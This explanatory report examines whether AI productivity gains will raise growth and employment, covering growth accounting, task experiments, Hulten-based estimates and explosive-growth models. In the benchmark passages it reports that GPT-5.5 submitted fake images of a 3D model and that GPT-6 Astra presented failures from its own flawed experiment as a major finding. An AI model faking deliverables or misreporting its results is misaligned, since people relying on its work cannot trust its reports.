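# Will AI productivity gains raise growth and employment? The productivity-to-abundance thesis and its critics

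## What the claim says and the terms it uses

The productivity-to-abundance thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) will make workers and firms more productive, that this will raise output and revenue, and that employment and general prosperity will rise as a result. Its most prominent advocate is Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the advanced chips on which AI systems run. In November 2025 Huang told TIME he was "fairly confident" that AI would "drive productivity, revenue growth, and therefore more hiring", on the condition that "the need is high for that particular industry" (Campbell, *The Architects of AI Are TIME's 2025 Person of the Year*, 2025). A month after TIME published the interview, Fore (2026), in *The job market is broken*, quoted the remark without the condition, which makes it read as a forecast for every industry.

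Huang had already given a second condition in July 2025, when he told CNN that productivity gains turn into job losses if "the world runs out of ideas". The same happens, he said, to anyone who has no new ideas and only wants to go on doing what they do now, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*. In 2026 he used this condition to criticize other executives. He said in an interview that the Miami Herald quoted that companies with imagination will "do more with more", while leaders who are out of ideas can only cut staff. His claim therefore requires customers to want more of the product and managers to think of something to do with the time they save. Huang also accepts that every job will change and that some will disappear. He left out both the conditions and this caveat in July 2026 when he said "Increasing growth drives more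 employment", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quoted him in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says AI is killing tasks not jobs*.

Huang also told TIME that AI will turn the world's gross domestic product (GDP), now roughly $100 trillion, into $500 trillion. GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. "Final" means that the flour a bakery buys counts only once, in the price of the bread. Huang named no year in the remark TIME printed, and AFP, in *Time magazine names 'Architects of AI' as Person of the Year* (2025), described the rise as happening "eventually".

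Because the forecast has no date, it is compatible with almost any view of what AI will do. A fivefold rise in ten years requires growth of about 17.5 percent a year, which no large economy has ever sustained for a decade. Over twenty years it requires 8.4 percent. Over fifty years it requires 3.3 percent, which is close to the world economy's growth rate in recent decades, when AI contributed little. If Huang meant dollars at future prices, less real growth would be needed, because inflation would account for part of the rise.

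### The five steps

Huang's sentence combines several claims, each of which can fail separately. With the promise of general prosperity included, the thesis has five steps.

1. AI raises output per hour. This is false if people spend the time they save on checking and correcting what the AI produced, or if the tasks it speeds up are too small a part of all work to matter. Huang himself does not expect a company to become more productive overnight by connecting to an AI service, as IANS reported in *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026).
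2. Higher output per hour raises GDP growth. This is false if the economy produces about as much as before with fewer hours of work. It is also false if a bottleneck, meaning a task or input that nobody can automate or expand quickly, limits total output however fast everything else becomes. There is a halfway case too, in which AI lifts output once and growth then drops back to its old rate.
3. Productive firms sell more and hire. This is false if customers buy little more when the price falls, or if firms meet the extra demand with machines alone.
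4. Jobs lost in one place are replaced elsewhere. This is false if the share of adults in work falls and stays down, whether because too few new jobs appear, because the people who lost the old ones cannot do them, or because machines take the new work too.
5. Most people share the gains. This is false if average income rises while the typical household's income stands still.

The later steps do not all depend on the earlier ones. In farming, step 3 failed while step 4 held. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that farm productivity outran the demand for food in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and farm employment collapsed. But factories and offices took on more people than the farms let go. Step 5 could in principle hold even if steps 3 and 4 both failed, if governments taxed the gains and paid them out, or if most people owned shares in the companies that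 made them. Steps 1 and 2 can also hold while all the later steps fail. The economic policy framework from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, cites a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which output doubles and wages collapse.

The thesis therefore depends on steps 1 and 2. It also needs either step 3 or step 4 for people to stay in work, and step 5 for most people to live in abundance. Most studies of AI at work address step 1, and their findings do not establish the other steps.

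### Output, hours and productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total output is then, by definition, output per hour multiplied by the number of hours. For growth rates of a few percent, the multiplication turns into an addition:

growth in output ≈ growth in labour productivity + growth in hours worked

Suppose an economy has 100 million workers, output that grows 3.5 percent a year, and an average working week that stays the same length. Productivity grows 3 percent a year in one case and 4 percent in another.

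| | Productivity grows 3% a year | Productivity grows 4% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth per year | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Growth in hours per year | about +0.5% | about −0.5% |
| Output after ten years | 41% higher | 41% higher |
| Workers after ten years | about 105 million | about 95 million |

The two economies have the same GDP, but one has gained 5 million jobs and the other has lost 5 million. We therefore can't determine from a report of AI-driven growth alone, even a reliable one, whether employment has risen or fallen.

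The identity holds whatever the causes are, so it cannot prove Huang right or wrong. It does show that he needs output to grow faster than productivity, because otherwise hours of work will not increase. For each percentage point that AI adds to productivity growth, output growth must also rise by a point just to keep hours growing at the same rate. The more productive AI makes workers, the faster output must grow for hours to increase. That depends on whether people want, and can pay for, that much more output.

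The same arithmetic applies within a firm. Huang told TIME that AI coding tools had helped Nvidia nearly quadruple the number of chips it produces per year while only doubling its head count. Chips per employee roughly doubled, but Nvidia still hired because chip sales grew faster than that. If output had grown by only half, the same productivity gain would have left Nvidia needing a quarter fewer people. However, Nvidia was selling during the largest boom its industry has known, and few firms that adopt AI can count on demand for their products quadrupling.

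Two things complicate the table. Hours can fall because people work shorter weeks, without anyone losing a job. Whether that is good for them depends on whether they chose it and what happened to their pay. The population also changes. If the number of adults grows 1 percent a year and hours grow 0.5 percent, total employment rises but the share of adults with a job falls, again assuming the working week stays the same length.

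Labour productivity can grow for two quite different reasons, and economists separate them with a second measure. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of labour and capital combined, the part of growth that more inputs do not explain. To find it, economists subtract from output growth the growth of capital and of hours, each weighted by its share of income. Suppose that in the first economy above capital grows 4 percent a year and earns a third of all income, while labour earns the other two-thirds:

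TFP growth = 3.5 − (⅓ × 4) − (⅔ × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 percent

Of the 3 percent growth in labour productivity, about 1.8 points come from using labour and capital better and about 1.2 from giving each worker more equipment. The distinction matters for AI because companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. That spending can raise output per hour simply by adding capital, which companies have to pay for.

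Economists hope for a lasting rise in TFP from a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. In his argument from history, Huang groups AI with these technologies. He told CNN that productivity and employment both rose over the last 300 years and over the 60 years of the computer era.

### Counting jobs and dividing income

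Whether employment has risen or fallen depends partly on which statistic is used. Three U.S. statistics come up often in arguments about AI.

Payroll jobs are the positions that employers report in a monthly survey, so a nurse who works for two hospitals counts twice and a self-employed plumber does not count. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployment rate, which comes from a separate survey of households, is the share of the labour force without a job. Labour force participation is the share of adults who are in the labour force.

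The unemployment rate excludes people who stop looking for work. For example, a town of 100 adults might have 60 people with jobs and 3 looking for one. Unemployment is 3 out of 63, or 4.8 percent, and labor force participation is 63 percent. AI then eliminates five of the jobs, and the five people who lose them don't look for new ones. Unemployment rises only slightly, to 3 out of 58, or 5.2 percent, even though the town has lost one job in twelve and participation has dropped to 58 percent. If the five had kept looking, unemployment would have risen to 12.7 percent.

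None of these figures measures pay. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. If an economy's income rises from 100 to 150 while the labour share falls from 60 to 40 percent, workers still receive 60 and the owners of capital receive the whole increase. Anthropic's framework uses the unemployment rate as its main trigger for government action because the public understands it and statisticians publish it regularly. It also recommends that governments watch participation, underemployment, wages and the labour share, since people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

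### Who expects what

The main positions on the thesis differ on how much growth AI will bring and how many jobs there will be. Huang expects a lot of growth and more jobs, and points to radiology and software engineering, where work has piled up faster than people can do it. In an interview that Axios published as *Nvidia CEO* (2026), he called the idea that AI could destroy half of American jobs "complete nonsense". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is more categorical and, in a passage that Tawil quotes, writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

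Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects even faster growth but fears job losses. In May 2025 he told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. According to saanyaojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, his January 2026 essay treated sustained GDP growth of 10 to 20 percent a year as plausible. His tone on jobs has shifted several times since. In May 2026 he took a softer line, suggesting that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the remaining 10 percent can expand to fill people's time, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (2026). A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote of a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss". In November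 he was still warning that AI could replace some entry-level office jobs within five years, as Puri reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (2026).

The two chief executives hardly disagree about the technology. Both expect AI that is smarter than humans soon, as Axios noted in *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). They disagree about steps 3 and 4. Amodei's reason is that AI substitutes for human thinking more generally than earlier machines did and changes the economy faster, so people who lose one kind of office work may find AI already doing the next kind.

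Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects little of either. He has written that neither theory nor data support the "exuberant forecasts" for generative AI, and he calculates only a modest gain. Tawil places him with "the patient", who think AI will displace and assist workers gradually over decades.

Some economists take a position between Acemoglu's and Amodei's. They expect AI to raise growth strongly but to leave it in single digits, because the parts of the economy that AI cannot speed up will hold back the parts that it can. Economists in this middle group differ in their forecasts for jobs. David Autor of MIT and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, whom Tawil calls conditional optimists, think new work could outweigh the losses if firms and governments steer AI towards helping workers, and if people get the chance to learn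 new skills. In a survey that Tawil cites, academic economists on average expected AI to become much more capable by 2030 but did not expect dramatically different economic outcomes by then.

Both chief executives have money at stake. Nvidia has a near-monopoly on advanced AI chips and earns more when companies buy AI, which they will do more readily if the public and politicians believe that it creates jobs. Anthropic sells AI that does office work, so a warning that such AI could replace half of junior office staff also promotes its product. TIME reported that by late 2025 the company was also planning to sell shares to the public. Critics including Huang have accused Amodei of "doom marketing", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). In his June essay, Amodei answers that he gives the warnings so that governments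 and companies have time to adapt. In July 2026, Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far and did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, which also fits poorly with the charge of marketing.

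## From time saved on a task to output per hour

The direct evidence for step 1, that AI raises output per hour, comes mostly from experiments in which researchers gave some workers an AI tool, withheld it from others and compared their work. These experiments measure single tasks, so economists use a formula to estimate how much the time saved would add to the output of a whole economy. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten, mainly because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take on.

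### Experiments on single tasks

Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran the best known of the early trials. In *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence* (2023), they gave 453 college-educated professionals two short writing tasks like those in their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT for the second task. They finished it in 40 percent less time than the others, and graders who did not know which writers had used AI rated their texts 18 percent higher.

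In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,200 customer support staff doing their ordinary work over many months, at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant followed each chat and suggested replies. Staff who had it resolved 14 percent more problems per hour on average. The newest and least skilled improved by about a third, while the most experienced hardly improved. The 14 percent average may understate the lasting effect. Aghion and Bunel point out in *AI and Growth* (2024) that the gain settled at about 25 percent after three months. The company decided who got the tool and when, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than a randomized trial would be.

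*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), a third early study, reported the largest effect. Researchers asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, took 71 minutes on average. The others took 161, so the tool cut the time by 55.8 percent.

The writing and programming trials used short tasks that require no knowledge of a particular employer or project. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead recruited 16 developers to do 246 real tasks in large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor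 Cursor with the Claude models of early 2025. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

The slowdown is poor evidence about workers in general, because the sample was only sixteen developers and they knew their material unusually well. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times is more useful. If experts can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time, we should be wary of surveys in which workers report how many hours AI saves them.

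By late 2025 the slowdown had probably disappeared. METR began a second trial that August with newer models and more developers. According to *AI coding tools and productivity*, the ten developers who returned from the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, while the 47 new ones were 4 percent faster, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the trial and estimates an average speedup of 6 percent, rising to 12 percent on tasks where the developers had expected AI to help a lot.

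These figures are probably too low. METR (2026) reported that many more developers than before had refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Presumably the people who gain most from AI are the most likely to refuse, so those who remain show a smaller effect. METR thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*).

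Researchers who run such a trial with the models of late 2026 will have the same trouble finding people willing to work without them, so they have to rely more on observing workers as they adopt AI. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) examines one company this way. As AI agents spread through its departments, Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Individual employees' output also rose when they took up new AI tools, so the increase cannot come only from abler people adopting AI first. But sales per salesperson also rise when customers want more of the product, and more code is not necessarily more useful software. The study is good evidence that AI can raise output per person in a company built around it, but it does not establish how much an ordinary firm would gain.

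### From tasks to the whole economy

To get from tasks to the economy, economists use a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In the version that matters here, Hulten's theorem says:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of total costs spent on the affected tasks × cost saving on those tasks

Suppose an economy spends 5 of every 100 dollars on bookkeeping, and AI makes bookkeeping 20 percent cheaper. That saves 20 percent of the 5 dollars, or 1 dollar in every 100. The people and equipment that dollar paid for can now make something else, so the economy produces about 1 percent more from the same inputs. Even an AI that did all the bookkeeping for free would add only about 5 percent, because bookkeeping was only 5 percent of spending.

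The theorem assumes that firms compete and already use their workers and machines efficiently, so a dollar's worth of labour freed in one place is worth a dollar elsewhere. It is exact only for small savings. The effect of a large saving depends on how easily people can substitute the cheaper task for other things.

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated as a working paper in 2024, uses four inputs in its calculation for the United States.

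- AI could affect 19.9 percent of tasks, weighted by their value in GDP. The figure comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged in 2023 which tasks language models could speed up substantially.
- Firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. Maja Svanberg and colleagues calculated this share for computer vision, meaning software that interprets images.
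- AI saves 27 percent of the labour cost of a task. This is the average of Noy and Zhang's 40 percent and the 14 percent from customer support.
- Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the cost of these tasks. The rest goes on capital, which the calculation assumes AI does not save.

Multiplying the first two inputs gives 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks, and multiplying the other two gives a cost saving of 14.4 percent on each task. The product of these two results is a TFP gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) records, because it used 57 percent for labour's share of the cost.

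Acemoglu considers even this estimate too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn and where success is easy to recognize. Much other work, such as diagnosing a patient who has several vague complaints, depends on context and has no objective measure of success from which a system could learn. Allowing for such tasks lowers the estimate to less than 0.53 percent.

The third input averages two different measures. Noy and Zhang measured time, while Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond measured output per hour, and 14 percent more output per hour means only 12 percent less time per problem. Using time for both lowers the average from 27 to 26 percent, so the mistake hardly matters compared with two of the other inputs.

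Aghion and Bunel use the same formula. They set the share of tasks that AI could affect at 60 percent and the share of those worth handing to AI at 50 percent. By including the GitHub Copilot trial, they get an average saving of 40 percent, and they keep the 57 percent labour share from Acemoglu's draft:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year

This is ten times Acemoglu's result. They put France's expected productivity growth at 0.5 percent a year, so AI would more than double it. We can start with Acemoglu's figures and change one input at a time to see where the difference comes from.

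| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.66% |
| Share of tasks AI could affect | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those worth handing to AI | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Same, with faster price falls | 23% | 80% | 2.3% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four, as in Aghion and Bunel | – | – | 6.8% |

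No single change brings the result close to 6.8 percent. Tripling one input, doubling another and raising a third by half multiplies the result by nearly ten, so economists who differ moderately on each input can reach very different answers. This also means that the experiments on speed, where researchers have put most of their effort, explain little of the disagreement.

The 60 percent is the weakest of Aghion and Bunel's inputs. It comes from Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, who rated whole occupations by the abilities they require. A manager's job can therefore count in full even if AI is no help with half of what the manager does. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the 60 percent is not a share of GDP, but assume that the GDP share is similar. If only half the work in those occupations qualified, their estimate would fall to 3.4 percent. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points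 a year, depending on which studies they take the inputs from.

Estimates from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, fall between these extremes. Its economists adapted Acemoglu's framework to calculate the gain sector by sector under slow, medium and fast adoption (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025). Their 2024 working paper, *Miracle or Myth?*, puts the TFP gain at 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year. By late 2025 the range was 0.3 to 0.9, according to a newer version of the abstract quoted on the Japanese economics blog himaginary (*奇跡か伝説か?*, 2025).

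Step 1 concerns output per hour, which also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, so the OECD's estimates for labour productivity are higher than those for TFP. The working paper estimates labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points a year. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* extends the method to the G7 and estimates gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year in the countries with the most work that AI can affect. Gains in other G7 countries could be up to 50 percent smaller than in the United States, according to Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) in *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*.

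*AI Economics* (2026) reports still higher estimates, of 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, when the same accounting framework takes its inputs from usage data for Anthropic's models. Huang's fivefold rise in GDP within twenty years would require growth about five points a year above the world economy's recent rate, far more than even the highest of these estimates.

### Which inputs are out of date

The 23 percent figure for profitable use is the easiest to reject. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel chose 50 percent because they expected computing costs to fall by 22 percent a year, to about a twelfth of their starting level after a decade. In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the progress of AI, reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, which is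 a larger fall in one year than Aghion and Bunel assumed for ten.

The share of tasks for which AI is cost-effective does not rise as fast as its price falls, however. Firms often want the newest model, which stays expensive, and they have to pay people to set it up and check its work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the two strongest public models, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Still, a cheaper model can now do much of what only an expensive one could do a year ago, so 23 percent looks much too low for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

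The share of tasks AI could affect has probably risen too. The best evidence is the Remote Labor Index, a test that the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI introduced in October 2025. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the test contains 240 paid projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields including architecture, video animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a human professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work, which human judges compare with the professional's. The score is the percentage of projects where the judges think a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

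When the index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. According to Scale AI, it had earned $1,720 out of a total project value of more than $144,000. Nearly half of the failed submissions were below professional standard, and over a third were incomplete or unusable, with truncated videos or empty folders. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

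The increase came partly from better models and partly from changes to the test. For the July round, the testers added a second AI agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. They also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for other models. The average project was worth about $600 to a human freelancer, so even spending $150 saves a lot of money if the work is good. When the testers tried replacing the human judges with AI, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself.

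We cannot put 41.3 percent into Hulten's formula because every project in the index is something one person can do alone at a computer from a written brief, and most work in the economy is not like that. Nurses, builders and shop staff do little such work, and office workers spend much of their time with other people. The index does show that AI can now complete many whole projects in fields like design and animation, whereas the 19.9 percent figure is based on judgments about the language models of early 2023.

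Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which is closer to an ordinary office job. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, such as graphic design, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had about the same background information as a new employee, its own workspace and one attempt without human help. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another's work. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average.

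Epoch treats 65 percent as a failure, since a colleague who handed in such work would have to redo part of it. In one example from *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a major finding about the models' abilities. A reader would need to understand the experiment well to notice the mistake.

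*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a further round of tests in November, with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt.

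We therefore have no good current figure for the saving in labour cost. The 27 percent figure describes people working with the tools of 2022 and 2023. Where AI can do a task acceptably by itself, it now saves nearly the whole labour cost. Epoch has reached that point with simple charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right in one try, and has partly automated their production. On the work in Epoch's test, people still have to find and fix the faults, and the saving could be large or zero.

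If the share of tasks stays at 19.9 percent, Aghion and Bunel's higher figures for profitability (80 percent) and labour saving (40 percent) give a gain of 3.4 percent over ten years, five times Acemoglu's 0.66 percent. A higher share of tasks would raise it further. Acemoglu's figure is therefore no longer a reasonable central estimate. However, his objection about hard-to-learn tasks fits Epoch's finding that the models did best at well-defined coding and data analysis and worst where the work needed judgment.

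### Why saved time may not become output

Under Hulten's formula, every hour saved on a task becomes useful output elsewhere. In practice, some of those hours are lost, starting with the time people spend checking the AI's work.

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. Giving it to an AI and checking the result takes 20 minutes, and if the result is unusable, the person has to do the task from scratch. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, handing over every task takes an average of 78.5 minutes per task, much longer than the 60 minutes it takes without AI. The person breaks even when the AI succeeds one time in three. At a 41 percent success rate, the average is 55 minutes, a saving of only 8 percent. At 80 percent, it is 32 minutes, a saving of nearly half.

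These numbers are invented, and someone who knows which tasks the AI will get right can do better. But they show how an often impressive tool can still slow an expert down, as in METR's first trial, and why the benefit may grow quickly once the tool becomes more reliable. The example also leaves out bad results that the person misses, which cause problems for the firm later.

When AI does most of the production, checking its work can become the main limit on output. By August 2026, the AI agents that Anthropic employees worked with interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which is new work.

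Waiting for other people also limits the time saved. *AI Economics* points out that a lawyer who drafts a document twice as fast still needs to meet the client, have colleagues review the draft and wait for a court date. Similarly, writing code is only 25 to 35 percent of the work of developing software, according to Dubach (2026). If AI halves the time spent on coding and nothing else changes, the whole job takes 12.5 to 17.5 percent less time. A 50 percent saving in a coding experiment is therefore consistent with a 15 percent saving in a software company. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, at least 65 percent of the work would remain.

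AI can also remove some of the waiting. In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one worker in five said that AI does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1 percent of respondents, according to Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*. Someone who no longer waits two days for a colleague's figures may gain far more than the hour the figures took to produce. The early experiments could not detect this gain, because each participant worked alone on a task from start to finish.

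Firms have to reorganize to get most of the benefit. If analysts produce reports twice as fast but the committee that reads them still meets once a month, the company makes no more decisions than before. Changing the committee takes longer than buying the software, and factories took decades to make the equivalent change for electricity. Reorganizing slowly delays the gains but doesn't necessarily reduce them, although a delay of several years would push much of the benefit outside the ten-year period these estimates cover.

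Finally, workers may keep the saved time for themselves, and the effect on productivity statistics depends on how they do it. If an employee finishes in six hours and spends the other two reading the news at their desk, the firm still records eight hours, so measured output per hour does not change. If the employee goes home after six hours and the firm records six, output per hour rises by a third while output stays the same. In that case step 1 holds and step 2 does not. Self-employed people can stop work early, whereas employees have a reason to hide the saving if they expect their manager to fill it with more work.

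### What the formula leaves out

Hulten's formula also misses some gains. It weights each task by what the economy already spends on it, so a task that nobody does has a weight of zero, however valuable it would be. Anthropic says its engineers used Fable 5.2 to move software to new systems when this would otherwise have been infeasible. The company spent nothing on those projects before, so the formula would count no gain from them, nor from a small shop getting legal advice it could never afford before. Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out improvements in quality, since it includes the time that Noy and Zhang's participants saved but not how much better their texts were.

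Acemoglu lists four ways AI could raise productivity, and *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses his list to criticize his estimate. AI can automate tasks people do now, make people better at the tasks they keep, improve tasks that machines already do, such as managing warehouse stock, and create new tasks and products. His estimate of 0.66 percent covers only the first two. Acemoglu replies that some new tasks are harmful. Firms that use AI to manipulate people online may earn more and raise GDP while leaving their customers worse off. This is a good reason to be careful about treating GDP as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't justify assigning new products a value of zero in a forecast of output.

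Faster research is potentially the largest omission from Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 points. They expect the boost to productivity growth from producing existing goods more cheaply to end once every firm has adopted AI, but growth could stay higher if AI speeds up the discovery of new ideas. They leave this effect out because they see no reliable way to measure it, and they say their figure may therefore be a lower bound. But they also warn that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep out new firms that would have used AI in better ways.

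The evidence that AI can do research is much stronger than it was when Aghion and Bunel wrote in 2024. Anthropic reports that its latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Neither result raises output per hour by itself. Aghion and Bunel's example is GNoME, an AI system that has suggested millions of possible new materials. Before a manufacturer can use any of them, someone has to make the material in a laboratory and test whether it works.

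## How fast the whole economy could grow

Even the highest estimates in the previous section have AI adding less than two percentage points to annual productivity growth. Many people who build AI expect far more. Moll and Imas (2026) collect some of their forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*. Amodei has spoken of 10 to 15 percent growth a year, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic has advised people to plan for an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists published estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.07 to 30 percentage points to annual growth.

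Growth rates are hard to picture, so Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the annual rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of only 4.7 percent a year, while becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent.

| Growth per year | Income after 15 years | Income after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
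| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The top row is roughly what Americans are used to, since average income in the United States has grown about 2 percent a year since 1880, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Growth would also take time to speed up. If it stays at 2 percent for the next five years, doubling income within 15 years would require growth of 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten, and a tenfold rise would require almost 25 percent.

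### When machines can do all the work

In an ordinary economy, the number of workers limits growth. A bakery with one baker gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a tenth, because nobody is there to use it. The same is true of a country that keeps adding equipment while its workforce hardly changes. But if machines could also do the baker's work, the bakery could buy ovens and machine bakers together, double its output, and spend part of the proceeds on doubling it again.

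In an economy where machines do everything, and where technology stands still, growth follows a simple rule:

growth = share of output reinvested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out

Even with full automation, growth would be explosive only if machines were cheap relative to what they produce. Suppose a fully automated economy reinvests 20 percent of its output, each dollar of machines produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. These figures are close to those for the United States today, and they give growth of only 3 percent a year. To reach 30 percent, each dollar of machines would have to produce $1.75 a year, enough to earn back a machine's cost in about seven months.

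In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue that AI could cause explosive economic growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year. They take an estimate that the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, and work out that hardware of that speed cost about $15,000 in 2023. If AI software used hardware as efficiently as the brain does, $15,000 would buy a machine worker as productive as the average American. In their model, an economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output would then grow by more than 30 percent a year, even with no further technical progress. The weak point is the software, because nobody knows how closely AI can match the brain's efficiency. A robot body would also cost extra.

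Their other main argument adds research. Part of the output pays for research, which makes all the machines more productive. Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on two numbers. One is the percentage by which output rises when the economy has 1 percent more of everything that people can build. Call it β. The other, r, measures how much research pays off. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for the US economy, which means that ten times as much research eventually makes technology only about twice as productive, because new ideas get harder to find. Growth accelerates without limit if

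β + r > 1

Today β is about a third, because people can build equipment but not workers. The sum is about 0.65, so growth settles at a steady rate. If machines can do all the work, β rises to about 1 and the sum to 1.32, and each round of growth is faster than the last. Growth still accelerates if land and other things that nobody can make more of keep β down to 0.8, because the sum is then 1.12, still above 1.

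Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100. They think regulation could prevent it, but only if countries coordinated for a long time despite strong incentives to build and use AI.

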